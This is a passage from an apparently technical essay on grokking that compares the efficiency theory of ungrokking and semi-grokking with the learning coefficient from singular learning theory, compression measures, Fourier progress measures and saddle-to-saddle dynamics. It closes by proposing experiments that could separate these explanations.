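for a given total w_G + w_M, which fixes the training loss. For κ below 2, the optimum is a mixture with w_M/w_G = (P_G/P_M)^(2κ/(2−κ)). If the memorising norm is twice the generalising one, the ratio is 1/4 for κ = 1 and 1/64 for κ = 1.5. For κ of 2 or more, the less efficient table gets no weight at all.

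### The critical dataset size

The generalising circuit should be more efficient once the training set is large enough. When one example is added to a training set of D examples, a network that already predicts it can keep its weights as they are, because its loss doesn't rise. A network that gets it wrong needs larger weights to fit it. A memorising circuit gets nearly every new example wrong, so its efficiency falls as D grows, while the efficiency of a generalising circuit stays constant. Memorising should be more efficient when there are only a handful of examples, so there is a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

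Four predictions follow, although the last is only a possibility that the theory allows:

1. At a fixed output size, the norm of a memorising network grows with D, and that of a generalising network doesn't.
2. A network that has already grokked will forget how to generalise if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.
3. The dataset size at which this happens doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, because weight decay penalises both circuits alike.
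4. Near the critical size, a network may generalise late and only partly, which they call semi-grokking.

They tested these on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113, whose table has 12,769 entries. They trained on random labels to isolate memorisation. To isolate generalisation, they trained on large datasets and kept networks in which the trigonometric algorithm supplied over 95% of the output. The norms behaved as predicted but varied considerably between random seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones.

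For ungrokking, they trained networks on the full table until test accuracy was perfect, then continued on a small subset. Final test accuracy dropped sharply, from high to near zero, as the subset got smaller. The curves were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. Their appendix has results on nine more tasks. For semi-grokking, they trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six ended with clearly partial generalisation, one at 83% accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

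Ungrokking is the best example in this literature of a phenomenon predicted before it was observed. The theory predicted that a critical dataset size exists and that weight decay doesn't shift it, but not what that size is. The measured size also depends on whether training starts from a grokked network or a random one. Networks reached about 70% test accuracy at 800 to 1,000 examples when ungrokking, but at close to 2,000 when semi-grokking from a random start. Varma and colleagues therefore call the idea of one critical size oversimplified. They expect that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully with more training, which may explain part of the gap.

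They say the theory's biggest limitation is its reliance on weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent also has a regularising effect that favours the generalising circuit, and that this adds to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why grokking slows as weight decay weakens but still happens without it.

### Could λ give the same number?

The efficiency theory and SLT compare the same two solutions, but SLT penalises a solution for needing precise weights and the efficiency theory penalises it for needing large ones. If weight decay acts as a Gaussian prior, the efficiency theory keeps the loss and the prior's penalty from the free energy and drops the λ log n term. The SLT and efficiency penalties both grow with the dataset for memorising solutions and stay constant for generalising ones. SLT therefore also implies a critical dataset size and could have predicted ungrokking,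 though nobody published that prediction before the experiment.

SLT can also estimate the critical size. Two solutions that fit the training data equally well have the same free energy, apart from the constant, when their λ is equal. In Panickssery and Vaintrob's experiments, λ̂ rose by about one for each entry that a network memorised, and was about 8p for a network that generalised. At p = 113, the two λ̂ values are equal at about 900 entries. If mirrored entries count only once, each distinct fact added about 1.6, and the crossing moves to about 560. The cruder estimate, which assigned a memorising learner log p for each entry, gives between 610 and 1,380 at this p. Varma and colleagues' range for ungrokking, 800 to 1,000, includes the first estimate, lies above the second and falls within the third.

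This agreement is weak evidence. The estimates come from smaller tables and a different set of networks, they leave out the constant, and the observation was known before the calculation was done. But the estimate also gives a new prediction. If the generalising λ is proportional to p, the critical size for addition modulo 59 should be about half that for modulo 113. The efficiency theory has no comparable formula, so a prediction from it would require measuring the norms of both kinds of network again at the new p.

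### Compression and Fourier measures

Compression gives a more direct measure of simplicity. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), DeMoss and colleagues discarded details of the weights that weren't needed to keep the loss low, then measured the size of the compressed network. The size rose while the network memorised and fell when it generalised, as λ̂ did in Cullen and colleagues' work. Zhang and colleagues' score, based on small random programs, also dropped at generalisation.

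The number of bits needed to specify a solution within a loss tolerance ε is roughly λ · log₂(1/ε) plus a constant. Compressed size measures this whole sum at one tolerance, while λ is the slope with respect to log₂(1/ε), so two networks can have the same λ and very different compressed sizes. The relation also suggests that one could check λ̂ without a sampler by compressing a network at several tolerances and measuring how fast its size grows. If the network takes 1,000 bits at one tolerance and 1,300 at one eighth of that tolerance, three halvings have added 300 bits, so λ is about 100. An inefficient compressor would overstate the size, but the slope would still be useful if the excess were the same at every tolerance.

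Fourier progress measures, by contrast, start with the algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used the frequencies their trained network relied on to define two measures. The restricted loss keeps only those frequencies in the output, which shows how well the trigonometric algorithm works by itself. The excluded loss removes them, which shows how well the network does without that algorithm. According to Varma and colleagues, the results show that the generalising circuit grows smoothly and keeps strengthening long after training accuracy reaches 100%.

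These measures identify what is forming inside the network, while λ̂ gives only one number for its complexity. But they require someone to have found the algorithm first, usually by examining the finished network, and λ̂ doesn't. The case for λ̂ is therefore strongest in networks that nobody understands. The two toy systems are useful for checking λ̂ because they are already understood, but this also means λ̂ is least needed there.

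### Stepwise learning without a posterior

In the superposition model, the main rival explanation is the saddle-to-saddle account. A saddle is a critical point from which the loss falls in at least one direction. Gradient descent slows down near a saddle, speeds up exponentially as it leaves along a downhill direction, and slows down again near the next saddle, so the loss curve looks like a staircase.

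A linear network that has to learn three independent components shows the whole pattern. Let the components have strengths 2, 1 and 0.5, and let the network represent each as a product of two weights that start out equal. Each product p then grows according to

dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

where s is the strength. Starting from p = 0.001, the products reach half their final size at times 1.9, 3.5 and 6.2. The loss falls in three steps, with the strongest component first. Each component that the network has learned also adds ½ to the count behind λ, so complexity rises as the loss falls. These are the opposing staircases of Chen and colleagues, but both the order and the timing come from the strengths and the starting size, and the number of samples plays no part. The slow start of the generalising circuit in Varma and colleagues' simulation works in a similar way, because each table's weight is a product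 of two factors and grows slowly when the factors start small.

Unlike SLT, the saddle account predicts that making the starting products ten times smaller delays each component by 1.15/s. This change leaves the posterior at a given sample size the same.

However, some plateaus in the superposition model are not saddles. Inside the pentagon's flat region, the sixth feature's bias and column can vary without changing the loss. The gradient for these parameters is exactly zero on every training example, so neither gradient descent nor batch noise can move them, and a run that settles well inside the region stays there. This explains without free energies why SGD never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. It also implies that the runs that moved from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon were close to the edge of the region, where small changes in the other weights could make the sixth output active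 again.

The saddle account explains the movement of SGD in this model better than the posterior does. But the learning coefficient predicts which polygons the posterior samples favour at sample sizes of 500 and 1,000, and the saddle account does not. The two accounts are therefore rivals only as explanations of the training runs.

### Experiments that would separate λ from its rivals

Curves from a single run can't show what λ̂ adds, since almost everything changes during grokking. It would be better to compare many networks at the same step and check whether λ̂ still predicts test loss among those with the same weight norm. Cullen and colleagues already have 100 seeds, enough for a first attempt, although their networks may be too alike to show much.

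Another way to test the measures could be to compare rescaled copies of one network. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next generally changes the norm and the Hessian trace, but not the function or λ. The estimate λ̂ could still differ between copies because the sampler is pulled towards the trained weights, and computing it for each copy would show by how much.

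For grokking, the most informative experiment would vary the noise. In Langevin dynamics at very low temperature T, the posterior depends only on the loss and the weight penalty, the two quantities in the efficiency theory. At higher T, the volume around each solution, and therefore λ, matters more. If efficiency alone sets the critical dataset size, that size should be the same at every T. If λ matters, raising T should move the critical size towards the size at which the memorising and generalising solutions have equal λ. Half the chains should start from a grokked network and half from a memorising one, because Varma and colleagues' results depended on the starting point.

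This design fails if the two solutions become equally efficient at the same dataset size where their λ values become equal. For p = 113, the available figures for these two sizes are close enough to make this a concern. The experimenters would first have to measure norm and λ̂ on the same networks, then choose a task in which the two sizes are far apart.
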